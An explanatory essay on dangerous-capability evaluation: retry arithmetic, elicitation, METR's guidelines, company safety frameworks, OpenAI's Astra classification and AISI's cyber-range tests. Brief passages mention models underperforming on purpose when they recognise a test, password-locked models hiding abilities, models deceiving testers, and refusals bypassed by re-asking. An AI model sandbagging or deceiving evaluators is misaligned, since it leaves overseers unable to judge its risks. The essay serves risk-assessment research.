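# Why AI risk assessors measure what a model can do at its best

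## Why one success in many attempts can be enough

Dangerous-capability evaluation tests AI models for abilities that could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making biological weapons. The companies that develop the most advanced models run these tests, as do outside organizations such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and METR, a research nonprofit. These assessors want to know whether anyone could cause serious harm with the model. A company that plans to use an AI agent (a model that uses tools and acts over many steps) to handle refunds has a different concern, which is whether the agent will work every time. If the company and a risk assessor each find a success rate of one in ten, the company will drop the agent, but the assessor may well conclude that the model is dangerous.

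Both can be right, because they need different statistics. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a network of nine countries and the European Union, recommends average accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for risk assessment. (The worst case for the public is the model at its most capable, so "worst case" there and "best case" here point at the same thing.)

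Capability is what a model can do, which depends heavily on the conditions. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* ties the word to performance "in specific conditions". Best-case or peak capability is the most a model can achieve when a given actor puts serious effort, tools and computing power into getting results from it. Evaluators call that effort elicitation. It takes place after training and can involve better prompts, added tools, further training or more attempts. Reliability is how consistently a system succeeds in ordinary use, and how predictably and harmlessly it fails. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally describes propensity as what a system tends to do, as distinct from what it can do. For example, a model may be able to write a working attack program but almost always refuse to. When evaluators assess the risk of misuse, they mostly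 disregard such refusals, because a determined user may find wording that gets round them.

Some philosophers would not call a one-in-ten success a capability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports an account in which being able to do something means that a system would reliably succeed if it "tried". Risk assessors drop the word "reliably" because an attacker can try many times and may need only one success.

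An attacker can choose a target and method that suit what the model does well, whereas a refund agent has to serve whichever customers turn up. The attacker can also discard a failed attempt and try again. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes this asymmetry in cybersecurity, where the attacker needs one successful exploit but the defender has to guard every way in. The harm may also be irreversible. Nobody can recall a released pathogen, and the failed attempts don't offset the harm it does.

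Evaluators are also few and short of time. AISI initially planned to spend "several weeks" on its most intensive tier of testing. After release, many more people work on a model for as long as they like, and some are better equipped. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a competition in which participants found more than 60,000 exploits against the safety guardrails of 19 AI systems already in use.

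### The arithmetic of retrying

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Researchers usually write this at-least-once rate as pass@k. The probability that all k attempts succeed is p^k, the every-time rate, or pass^k. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends pass@k for tools where one success matters and pass^k for agents that have to be consistent, such as those that deal with customers.

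| Chance of success per attempt (p) | Attempts (k) | At-least-once rate | Every-time rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 65% | one in ten billion |
| 0.1 | 50 | 99.5% | practically zero |
| 0.01 | 100 | 63% | practically zero |
| 0.9 | 10 | over 99.99% | 35% |

The last row shows how hard the business question is. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten has a 65% chance of failing at least one of its first ten customers. An attacker with a tool that works one time in ten has the same chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries.

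Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, dislikes the at-least-once rate for this reason. In *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*, Brooker (2026) points out that a twenty-sided die "passes" 99.4% of the time when given a hundred rolls, and that some fairly low k will make almost anything look good. He is writing about products, and he makes an exception for simple tasks with reliable checking and no human waiting on the result. Many attacks fit that exception. His complaint still applies to risk assessment in one respect, because k has to be based on how many attempts an attacker could realistically make. If k were unlimited, every model with any chance of success would count as dangerous.

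### When retrying works

An attacker benefits from repeated attempts only if each attempt takes little time or money, the attacker can recognise success, failure goes unpunished, and the attempts do not all fail for the same reason.

An attacker whose tool works one time in ten needs ten attempts on average, so a success costs ten times as much as a single attempt. That may still be very little for a program that probes a copy of some software, but in biology an attempt can take materials and laboratory work. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports two contrasting findings. In one study, non-experts with an advanced model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants, access to mid-2025 models had no significant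 effect on whether people completed a multi-stage procedure. The contrast is consistent with physical attempts being a bottleneck, though neither result isolates the price of an attempt as the cause.

One right answer among ten is of little use to someone who cannot tell which it is, since picking at random gives only a 10% chance of success. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) therefore assumes a perfect verifier when it derives the at-least-once rate. Hackers often have something close to one, because they can see whether an exploit has opened the system. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that extra computing power helps agents most where they can check their own work, for example by running code. By contrast, every model levelled off within its usual budget on HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark.

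Punishment changes the formula. Let d be the chance that a failed attempt ends the whole campaign, because the police make an arrest, say, or the target's owners notice and close the hole. Each attempt then has three possible outcomes:

- success, with probability p
- a failure that ends the campaign, with probability d(1 − p)
- a failure that leaves the attacker free to go on, with probability (1 − d)(1 − p)

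If nothing else limits the number of attempts, the sequence stops only at a success or a campaign-ending failure, so the chance that it stops in a success is p/(p + d(1 − p)). For p = 0.1, this is 100% when d is 0, 69% when d is 0.05, and 18% when d is 0.5. An attacker who gets few tries benefits from reliability almost as much as a bank does. When d is 0.5, raising p from 0.1 to 0.5 increases the chance of eventual success from 18% to 67%.

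The value of d can differ between stages of one attack. Developers who monitor use of their models can cut off malicious users, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, although some misuse is hard to detect. A banned user may also open another account, so a ban may not end the campaign. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). Zhang stresses that the developer can then neither watch what people do with the model nor take it back. An attacker can practise in private, with d close to zero, and approach the live target only with a method that already works.

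Retrying also doesn't help if a model fails the same tasks every time. If a model always solves 10% of a benchmark's tasks and never solves the other 90%, its average success rate, at-least-once rate and every-time rate are all 10%, however many attempts it gets at each task. Putting the average into the formulas as p = 0.1, with k = 10, would wrongly give an at-least-once rate of 65% and an every-time rate of one in ten billion.

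Assessors should apply the formula to each task, using that task's own p, and then average the results. When tasks differ in difficulty, applying the formula to the average p overstates how much retrying helps. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) works out what happens on benchmarks with many tasks where p is close to zero. On each task, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, but the benchmark's average improves far more slowly because some very hard tasks always remain unsolved.

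In *Bank-World*, Rupawalla (2026) gave four models eight attempts at each of 50 simulated banking tasks. On the 25 tasks that came as a single assignment, Claude Opus 5.5 fully passed 42% of its attempts. If every attempt at every task had had that same 42% chance, Opus would be expected to pass at least once on about 99% of the tasks and all eight times on about 0.1%. It actually passed at least once on 17 tasks (68%) and all eight times on 6 (24%). On one task, all 32 attempts by the four models failed the same check. In the failure that Rupawalla traced, the agent read how much of a loan the customer had already drawn but left that sum out of its calculation. Eight failures do not show that a model's chance of passing is zero, because a model with a 5% chance per attempt would fail eight times in a row about two times in three.

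On the other 25 tasks, where a simulated colleague supplied information and changed instructions along the way, the choice of measure reversed the ranking of two models. GPT-6.1 Sol fully passed 42.5% of its attempts and Grok 4.7 passed 36.5%. Sol passed five tasks every time and Grok passed none. Yet Grok passed at least once on 22 tasks, against 14 for Sol. On these figures a bank would choose Sol, and someone who needed a single success on as many different tasks as possible would choose Grok. (The sample is small, and the differences in average scores on these tasks were inconclusive.)

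### Best case for whom?

An attacker whose attempts keep failing in the same way can change the prompt, the tools or the model. These changes take skill and money, so the best a model can do depends on what kind of person is using it.

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes the techniques and who can use them. Evaluators write prompts that encourage the model to plan or to split up a task. They give it a command line or internet access, and they generate several answers and keep the best. They may also build a scaffold, which is software that runs the model in a loop and feeds results back to it, or have several copies of the model criticise one another. AISI cites research in which such methods improved performance as much as a five- to twenty-fold increase in training compute would. Malicious actors differ in technical skill, which raises p in the calculation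 above, and in how much computing power they can pay for, which raises k. They also differ in subject expertise, which helps them write good prompts and recognise the attempt that worked.

So an evaluator needs a threat model to decide whom to imitate. A threat model states who might cause a harm, with what resources and by what steps. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* says that if the actor is a beginner, the test prompts should reflect a beginner's limited experience, and evaluators could take them from recorded conversations with such users. More specialised elicitation is for when the concern includes motivated and well-resourced actors. Zhang proposes that developers specify the actor's technical sophistication, prior knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before they test.

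A test score is hard to turn into a statement about risk without such an account. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) argues more generally that capability results alone cannot express risk. CSIS pictures each actor on a ladder with some rungs already in place, such as expertise, materials or staff, and asks which of the missing rungs a model supplies. The same model may bring a well-equipped laboratory within reach of a harmful outcome but leave a novice far from it.

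How a company releases a model also affects whose best results with it assessors should consider. Company safety frameworks set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company has to apply stronger safeguards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that developers should judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could extract through fine-tuning (further training on chosen data). They may judge a closed model as they intend to run it, with refusals and monitoring in place. An open-weight model would then cross the same threshold at a lower measured ability. The more lenient standard for closed models depends on keeping their weights secure, and Barnett and Thiergart (2024) report in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that experts thought determined states could steal such weights.

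### What a failed test leaves open

When a model completes a task, evaluators know it can do at least that much, which Barnett and Thiergart call a lower bound on its capability. A failure doesn't establish an upper bound, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have got the best out of the model. In an old example that Barnett and Thiergart cite, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of programming flaw, in a published benchmark. When other researchers put the same model into a better scaffold, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. Most of the gain came from the change of method, and retries in the original set-up might never have revealed it.

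Tests can also miss a capability by chance. A model with a 3% success rate on a task has about a 5% chance of failing all of a hundred independent tests. If users then make a hundred more independent attempts after release, there is about a 95% chance that at least one will succeed.

Computing power also limits tests. Evaluators normally set a token budget, the amount of text a model may read and write during one attempt, and stop the attempt when the budget runs out. If the score is still rising at that point, AISI treats that score as a lower bound. On AISI's narrow cyber tasks, the leading models' 80% time horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 when the budget went from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million. The 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time.

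When a leading model fails a task in all of many trials, Anthropic advises readers to suspect that the task is broken before concluding that the model is incapable. Barnett and Thiergart also raise the possibility that a misaligned model might recognise a test and underperform on purpose.

For misuse, at least, evaluators need only do better than the attackers, not find the model's absolute limit. They have some advantages, such as access to versions of the model without safety training. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can likely outdo amateurs but may not match a state. In 2024 AISI judged that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to come near what a well-motivated actor could achieve. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still holds that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability, and that most evaluations tend to underestimate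 the worst case. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers tightened safeguards in 2025 because they could not exclude that a new model had crossed a threshold.

Elicitation can also overstate what a model can do. If evaluators tune their prompts on the same tasks they later report, the score partly reflects practice on those tasks and is higher than the model would get on new ones. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore suggests, as a starting point, that evaluators tune on 70–80% of the tasks and keep the other 20–30% unseen for the final test.

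## How METR and the AI companies wrote peak capability into their rules

Many AI companies publish a frontier safety policy, which sets out how they will test their most advanced models for severe risks and what safeguards they will add as the models become more capable. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and by December 2025 twelve companies had such a policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A policy built on capability thresholds depends on how hard the evaluators try, because a company that tests half-heartedly may not notice when its model crosses a threshold. In March 2024 METR published guidelines that set out a procedure for testing thoroughly.

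### METR's procedure

METR wanted a score that reflects what a model could do after a plausible amount of further work, for three reasons. People may modify the model, for instance if a company releases the weights, a thief takes them or an employee fine-tunes a copy. Even if the weights are secure, the users of a widely released model may find prompts and tools that the evaluators did not. A developer could also cheat by adjusting a model to fail the particular tasks in a test while keeping most of the underlying ability. This is harder when evaluators actively work to bring that ability out.

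So that evaluators wouldn't have to do all that further work, METR had them do the basics, examine the remaining failures, and judge which ones someone else could easily fix.

The basics are fairly demanding. Evaluators fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and act as an agent. They also give it the best scaffold available, which at a minimum lets it reason in writing, run commands and keep track of long tasks. If they have several versions of the model, they use the one that performs best. They practise on one set of tasks and keep another for the final score. Then they read the failed attempts and sort them:

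- **Spurious failures** say little about ability, and a bug fix, a better scaffold or a little training removes them on nearly all tasks. METR's examples include refusals, a bug that cuts off the instructions, and an agent that submits its answer unchecked with plenty of its token budget left.
- **Real failures** have no obvious fix. The model reasons wrongly about a tricky technical concept, say, or struggles to use information from earlier in the task.
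- **Tradeoffs** have an easy fix for the task at hand that may cause trouble on others. An agent that carefully checks every step may run out of tokens, but if evaluators train it to check less, it may make more mistakes elsewhere.

METR offered a rough test for spurious bad habits. An attentive person with no expertise in the subject should be able to spot and correct them, and they should mostly go in the same direction. A model that always underestimates how hard its tasks are probably has a habit that training can remove, while one that underestimates some and overestimates others is more likely to have a real problem.

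On the practice tasks, evaluators fix or patch every spurious failure and try to remove the other kinds too. If new kinds of failure keep appearing, they may stop after dealing with the five most important causes. On the final tasks, they can repair a spurious failure and run the task again, patch it and continue from that point, or count the attempt as a success. Real failures on the final tasks still count as failures. Evaluators may treat tradeoffs as spurious, or work on them during practice and count any that remain as failures.

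Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at the final tasks. It succeeds in six, refuses in five, gets the format of a command wrong in three and makes a reasoning error in six. Its raw score is 30%. The reasoning errors are real failures, but the eight refusals and formatting errors are spurious. If the evaluators count those eight attempts as successes, the score rises to 70%. If they instead fix the problems and rerun those attempts, and the reruns succeed half the time, as the other 12 attempts did, the score will be about 50%. Counting spurious failures as successes is quicker, but it can overstate ability, because a model that refused might have made a reasoning error if it had tried. In a test for danger, overstating ability is at least more cautious than understating it.

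METR also listed warning signs, such as very uneven results on the same task (for example, 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10). An attacker might be happy with the 9, but the spread could mean that the task is ambiguous, that the agent sometimes crashes, or that a lucky guess scores well on the test, even though it may not work on a real target. METR suggested checking the procedure itself by running it on a model whose ability evaluators already know, or on a "password-locked" model, which researchers have trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password.

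At the end, the evaluators write a report that explains every imperfect attempt on the final tasks. They declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that their safety margin covers what later work might add. METR wanted people to check these declarations afterwards, by having another team try to beat the score or by comparing the forecast with what the model later did.

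METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It had not yet run a full evaluation this way, or confirmed by experiment that the three kinds of failure are distinct and respond to further work as expected. In December 2025, METR still said that exploring a model's capabilities comprehensively is generally challenging, even within one field such as cyberattacks, and warned that evaluations without dedicated elicitation may significantly underestimate those capabilities.

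### What the companies now promise

Seven of the twelve policies that METR compared in 2025 included commitments on elicitation. They differ in whose effort the evaluators have to match.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), evaluators try to approximate everything that the adversary in the company's threat model could extract. They use the most capable settings, the best scaffolds available and a version of the model that almost never refuses. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, evaluators should also fine-tune the model. OpenAI regards the result as a lower bound because scaffolds and elicitation techniques keep improving, and it commits to reassessing its tests as they do. OpenAI was still using this version's threshold definitions in August 2026.

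Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) commits the company to "seek to" test models with suitable scaffolding, computing power and other additions, to assess the systems that people will probably build with them, given the threats Google has identified. The equivalent clause in version 3.0 mentioned neither computing power nor specific threats. Google also admits that other actors may put "significantly more effort" into eliciting capabilities than it puts into assessing risk, and concludes that its evaluations have to be conservative. It sets alert thresholds meant to warn it if a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment.

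Google exempts the ability to do AI research from this reasoning. Attackers may try harder than a company's weapons testers, but Google's own researchers have every reason to get as much help with AI research from its models as they can, and Google doesn't expect any other group to put significantly more effort into that research than it does. So it may judge how close a model is to the threshold partly from how much its own research is speeding up, in addition to running tests.

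This seems reasonable as long as no rival is much better at getting research out of a model and Google can tell how much of its progress comes from the models. The evidence also comes late, since a model has to be in use before it can speed anything up. OpenAI has a similar measure, which it calls a "lagging indicator". It is met when a generation's worth of model improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that pace continues for several months. Both companies measure sustained performance rather than the best result in many attempts, which fits the risk because a model will accelerate a research programme mainly by being useful day after day.

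Anthropic has moved furthest from fixed rules. Its first policy, published in September 2023, six months before METR's guidelines, required evaluators to use 1% of compute for elicitation and keep a sixfold buffer. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced these figures with a general requirement to match the expected efforts of potential adversaries, because specific methods go out of date. Version 2.2, from May 2025, still had a detailed clause, which METR reproduces. It required Anthropic's researchers to show that they could not get sufficiently useful results from a model even with resources comparable to a realistic attacker's. They also had to assume that users might get round the safeguards or steal the weights, and to test versions without safety training.

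Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, no longer contains that clause and sets no standard for elicitation. In it, Anthropic promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, for example through capability evaluations. The company publishes its evidence and reasoning in a Risk Report every three to six months, and in some cases must submit the report to outside reviewers who know how evaluations can mislead. Anthropic may well test as hard as before, and it deals with legal requirements in separate documents. But readers of the policy can no longer tell in advance what a sufficient test would be, and have to judge each report once it is published.

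Microsoft says evaluators should extrapolate from their own elicitation resources to those of the actors in each threat model. Amazon promises "maximal capability evaluations" to find the "outer bounds" of its models' critical capabilities. That is a much stronger aim than OpenAI's aim of finding a lower bound, and existing tests can't guarantee that Amazon will meet it.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, calls for "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". Signatories have to minimise the risk that their tests understate what a model can do and the risk that the model deceives its testers. The code suggests fine-tuning, prompt engineering, and adjusting computing power, rate limits, scaffolding and tools. This standard rises as techniques improve, but it doesn't specify an attacker whose time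 and money evaluators must match. The code also covers propensities, so a company can't satisfy it by measuring peak capability alone.

Some thresholds include consistency, even though the companies use peak elicitation to test for them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, has a middle tier for cyberattacks whose examples include "consistency in operations to scale damage or avoid discovery". One of Meta's threat scenarios is that small groups with low or moderate skills can "consistently execute" complex laboratory protocols. In these cases, a failed attempt is expensive or gives the attacker away. The evaluator then has to find out how reliable a determined attacker could make the model, which may be much more reliable than it is for ordinary users.

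### Two decisions at OpenAI

OpenAI's framework has two thresholds for cyber capability. A model at the High level removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyberattacks, and OpenAI must put safeguards in place before releasing it. A model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development.

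On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It based this on a few days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments. It had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the High level.

OpenAI tightened security around Astra with isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection for the weights. It set up monitors to read the model's written reasoning wherever Astra worked as an agent, including in training, and to trigger a security response to risky actions. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI is supposed to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.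 OpenAI announced only a partial pause, with development continuing under stricter controls.

After more testing, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. The finding is about peak capability, since it describes what Astra can do "with the right tools and access". *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that OpenAI released the model within days. According to ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026), OpenAI limited the release to certain organisations and to defensive uses, with more advanced functions to follow in stages through Daybreak, a programme for defenders. The measured peak therefore determined which safeguards Astra needed, and OpenAI then took those safeguards into account when deciding on release.

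A year earlier, in August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models, a release it could not take back. Before the release, Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI estimated the worst that someone could do with the models in biology and cybersecurity. For their study, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, they made versions of gpt-oss as dangerous as they could, then compared them with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with other open-weight models. The altered models did worse than o3, which OpenAI had placed below the High level in both fields. Compared with the other open-weight models, they might have added slightly to what was possible in biology, but they did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models.

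The gpt-oss study follows the framework's rule that evaluators should fine-tune a model if its weights will be public. Its conclusion holds for the techniques that OpenAI's researchers had at the time. People who download the weights can apply newer techniques as they appear.

### Does "cannot rule out" let missing evidence decide?

One might object that OpenAI's August announcement treated a lack of evidence as a finding. Tests give only lower bounds on capability, so a company that took "cannot rule out" literally would have to treat every model as Critical. It would also delay models that OpenAI itself wants defenders to use for finding flaws before attackers do.

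OpenAI replies in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it needs a safety margin because later users may get more out of a model than its testers did. "Out of an abundance of caution", OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. It also points out that failing some of its tests can help to show that a model is below a threshold. When a model passes, evaluators lose that evidence, but the pass doesn't show that the model has reached the threshold. For example, a model that can't exploit simple flaws is unlikely to break into well-defended systems, while one that can exploit them may or may not be able to.

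This is a good answer to the literal version of the objection, since OpenAI declared Astra potentially Critical because the model performed strongly, not because OpenAI had failed to test it. But someone still has to decide how much doubt is enough, and OpenAI describes that decision as a "holistic judgment", which outsiders can't easily check. Astra was also a convenient case because OpenAI settled the question in 25 days. In biology, conclusive evidence might require someone to make the weapon, so a provisional classification could last indefinitely.

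The companies have also placed the burden of proof differently. Anthropic's 2024 policy required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Google's current framework treats the risk as acceptable if the company's assessment indicates that the model hasn't reached any threshold. Google relies on conservative tests and alert thresholds to catch models that come close.

### Do the tests match real attackers?

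Most of these rules assume that the company's testers can do roughly what an attacker would do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, one of which was whether the company justified its elicitation methods as comprehensive enough to match those of threat actors. OpenAI scored 90% on that criterion. Anthropic and Microsoft each scored 75%; both acknowledged the need to match realistic attackers and listed some methods, but neither gave quantitative details. Five companies scored zero.

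The scores involve subjective judgement and cover what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. They also predate the current Anthropic and Google texts, so Anthropic's 75% reflects the clause it has since dropped.

METR had wanted a separate team to try to beat the evaluators' score, but Stelling and colleagues found that companies made little commitment to letting outsiders even repeat the evaluations. Anthropic scored highest on that criterion with 50%, followed by OpenAI with 25%, and both left outside involvement to their own discretion. Ten of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on monitoring changes outside their own models, such as attackers' growing abilities or the falling cost of elicitation. A company that doesn't track these changes could match realistic attackers when it tests a model and fall behind them a year later, even if the model hasn't changed.

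## AISI's simulated network attack, first solved in three attempts out of ten

AISI tests how well a model could attack a company by having it attack a simulated computer network, called a cyber range. The model has to find and exploit weaknesses in the network. AISI built one range, The Last Ones, to resemble a corporate network, with about 20 machines in four sub-networks. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over entirely. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

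In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the simulated attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A company would be unlikely to buy a security-testing tool that fails seven times in ten, but AISI concluded that Mythos could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access.

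AISI's other range at the time was Cooling Tower, which *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos got stuck in the ordinary IT parts of the network and did not finish, so AISI could not tell how well the model would have handled the industrial equipment.

Anthropic then gave AISI a later checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 could nearly complete it, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

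A model has to be reliable at each step to finish a 32-step attack even occasionally. If every step had the same independent chance of success, a model would need about a 96% chance at each step to finish 30% of its attempts, and about 98% to finish 60%. A small improvement in reliability per step can therefore double the number of complete attacks. The real steps are not equally hard, though. A model with a 96% chance at every step would complete 18 steps on average, but Mythos completed 22, so its failures probably clustered around some of the later steps.

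### What ten attempts can establish

Three successes in ten suggest that p, the chance of success per attempt, is about 0.3. But ten attempts are few. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the result reasonably well, runs from about 7% to 65%. If attempts are independent, the at-least-once and every-time rates are:

| Chance of success per attempt | At least once in 5 | All 5 | At least once in 10 |
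|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 30% | practically zero | 52% |
| 30% | 83% | 0.2% | 97% |
| 65% | 99.5% | 12% | over 99.9% |

Even at the bottom of the interval, an attacker who can make ten attempts succeeds at least once about half the time, so AISI's conclusion doesn't depend on knowing p precisely. A company that needed five successes in a row would learn much less from the same ten attempts, because its chance of getting them could be anywhere from almost zero to one in eight.

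Ten attempts are also too few for close comparisons. The newer checkpoint succeeded in 6 of its 10 attempts and the earlier one in 3, but two equally capable models would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. However, the newer checkpoint's results on Cooling Tower also suggest that it is more capable.

Attempts are cheap by the standards of professional hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token attempt at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Mythos may cost more, but even at $500 an attempt, a success would cost about $1,700 on average if each attempt has a 30% chance of succeeding, and about $7,100 if the chance is 7%.

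The same research shows why price alone is a poor guide to what an attacker could achieve. An attempt by DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, costs an estimated $1.19, so an attacker could make about 70 for the price of one by Opus. But DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was already behind the leading models. GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, costs about $46 per attempt. On average it matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. If a model gets stuck at the same step every time, 70 attempts get no further than one. AISI can't tell from these results whether the models lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

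DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused some of AISI's shorter cyber tasks, and AISI got past these refusals by asking a few more times.

### Longer attempts or more of them?

An attacker with a fixed amount of computing power can use it for one long attempt or several short ones. No model that AISI tested could finish The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so ten attempts of 10 million tokens each would probably all have failed, despite using as many tokens in total as one full attempt. The p in the retry formula therefore applies only to attempts of a particular length.

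AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes a March 2026 study in which AISI and Irregular, an AI security company, gave older and newer models much larger budgets than usual on their private cyber tests. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and software summarised earlier work so that the models could keep track of it. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. An attempt cost around $10 on average and never more than $60.

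AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. An attacker could instead spread the 50 million tokens over 25 short attempts. If each had an independent 5% chance on every task, at least one would succeed 72% of the time, so the short attempts would work better than the long one. But if the model solves the same 5% of tasks every time, 25 short attempts will still solve only those tasks.

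Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. On difficult tasks, this cost first fell as the budget grew, because more attempts had time to succeed. It then rose because the extra tokens went to attempts that had already gone wrong. An attacker would do best to abandon an attempt near the budget where cost per success is lowest, then start again.

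*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, covering software engineering, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. It also includes AISI's existing data from The Last Ones and a set of shorter cyber tasks, bringing the total to seven benchmarks and up to 12 models. On the five main benchmarks, each model made five attempts at every task under each of two conditions. In both, it could revise and resubmit its answer. In one condition, it was told after each answer whether the answer was right, or how well it scored, while in the other it was told only that the answer had been saved.

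Larger budgets helped very unevenly:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (software) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
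| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Scores on the software benchmarks rose little, partly because their usual budgets are already large. HealthBench scores barely rose even with a budget over 600 times as large.

On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models resubmit raised scores by 25 points when they were told whether they were right and by 9 points when they were not. The difference was smaller on SWE-Bench Pro and not statistically significant on the other three benchmarks. Models can often run software to see whether it works, which may make it less useful to tell them whether they are right on coding tasks.

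On HealthBench, models often gave a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. McFadyen and colleagues normally counted a model's best answer, but when they counted only its first or last, HealthBench scores fell the most and SWE-Bench Pro scores did not fall at all. Someone using a model for a medical question may therefore have the right answer on the screen without knowing it, whereas a hacker can usually tell when they have gained control of a machine.

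McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long attempt with several short ones on the same total budget. Splitting the budget helped most on HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam, where each question is self-contained. It helped least on tasks where a model's changes to its environment persist, as they do in a network attack, because a new attempt loses the progress made in the previous one.

The newer Mythos checkpoint's average progress on The Last Ones levelled off before the 100 million tokens ran out, although the model had not completed every step in every attempt. For that model in AISI's set-up, starting a new attempt was probably a better use of tokens than extending an existing one.

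### AISI's measures of consistency

AISI also measures what models can do reliably. Its cyber time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, so a length at which it succeeds three times in ten is beyond its horizon. AISI calculates horizons from a suite of self-contained tasks. It timed human experts on these tasks or asked them to estimate how long the tasks would take. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon of the leading models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were later well above that trend.

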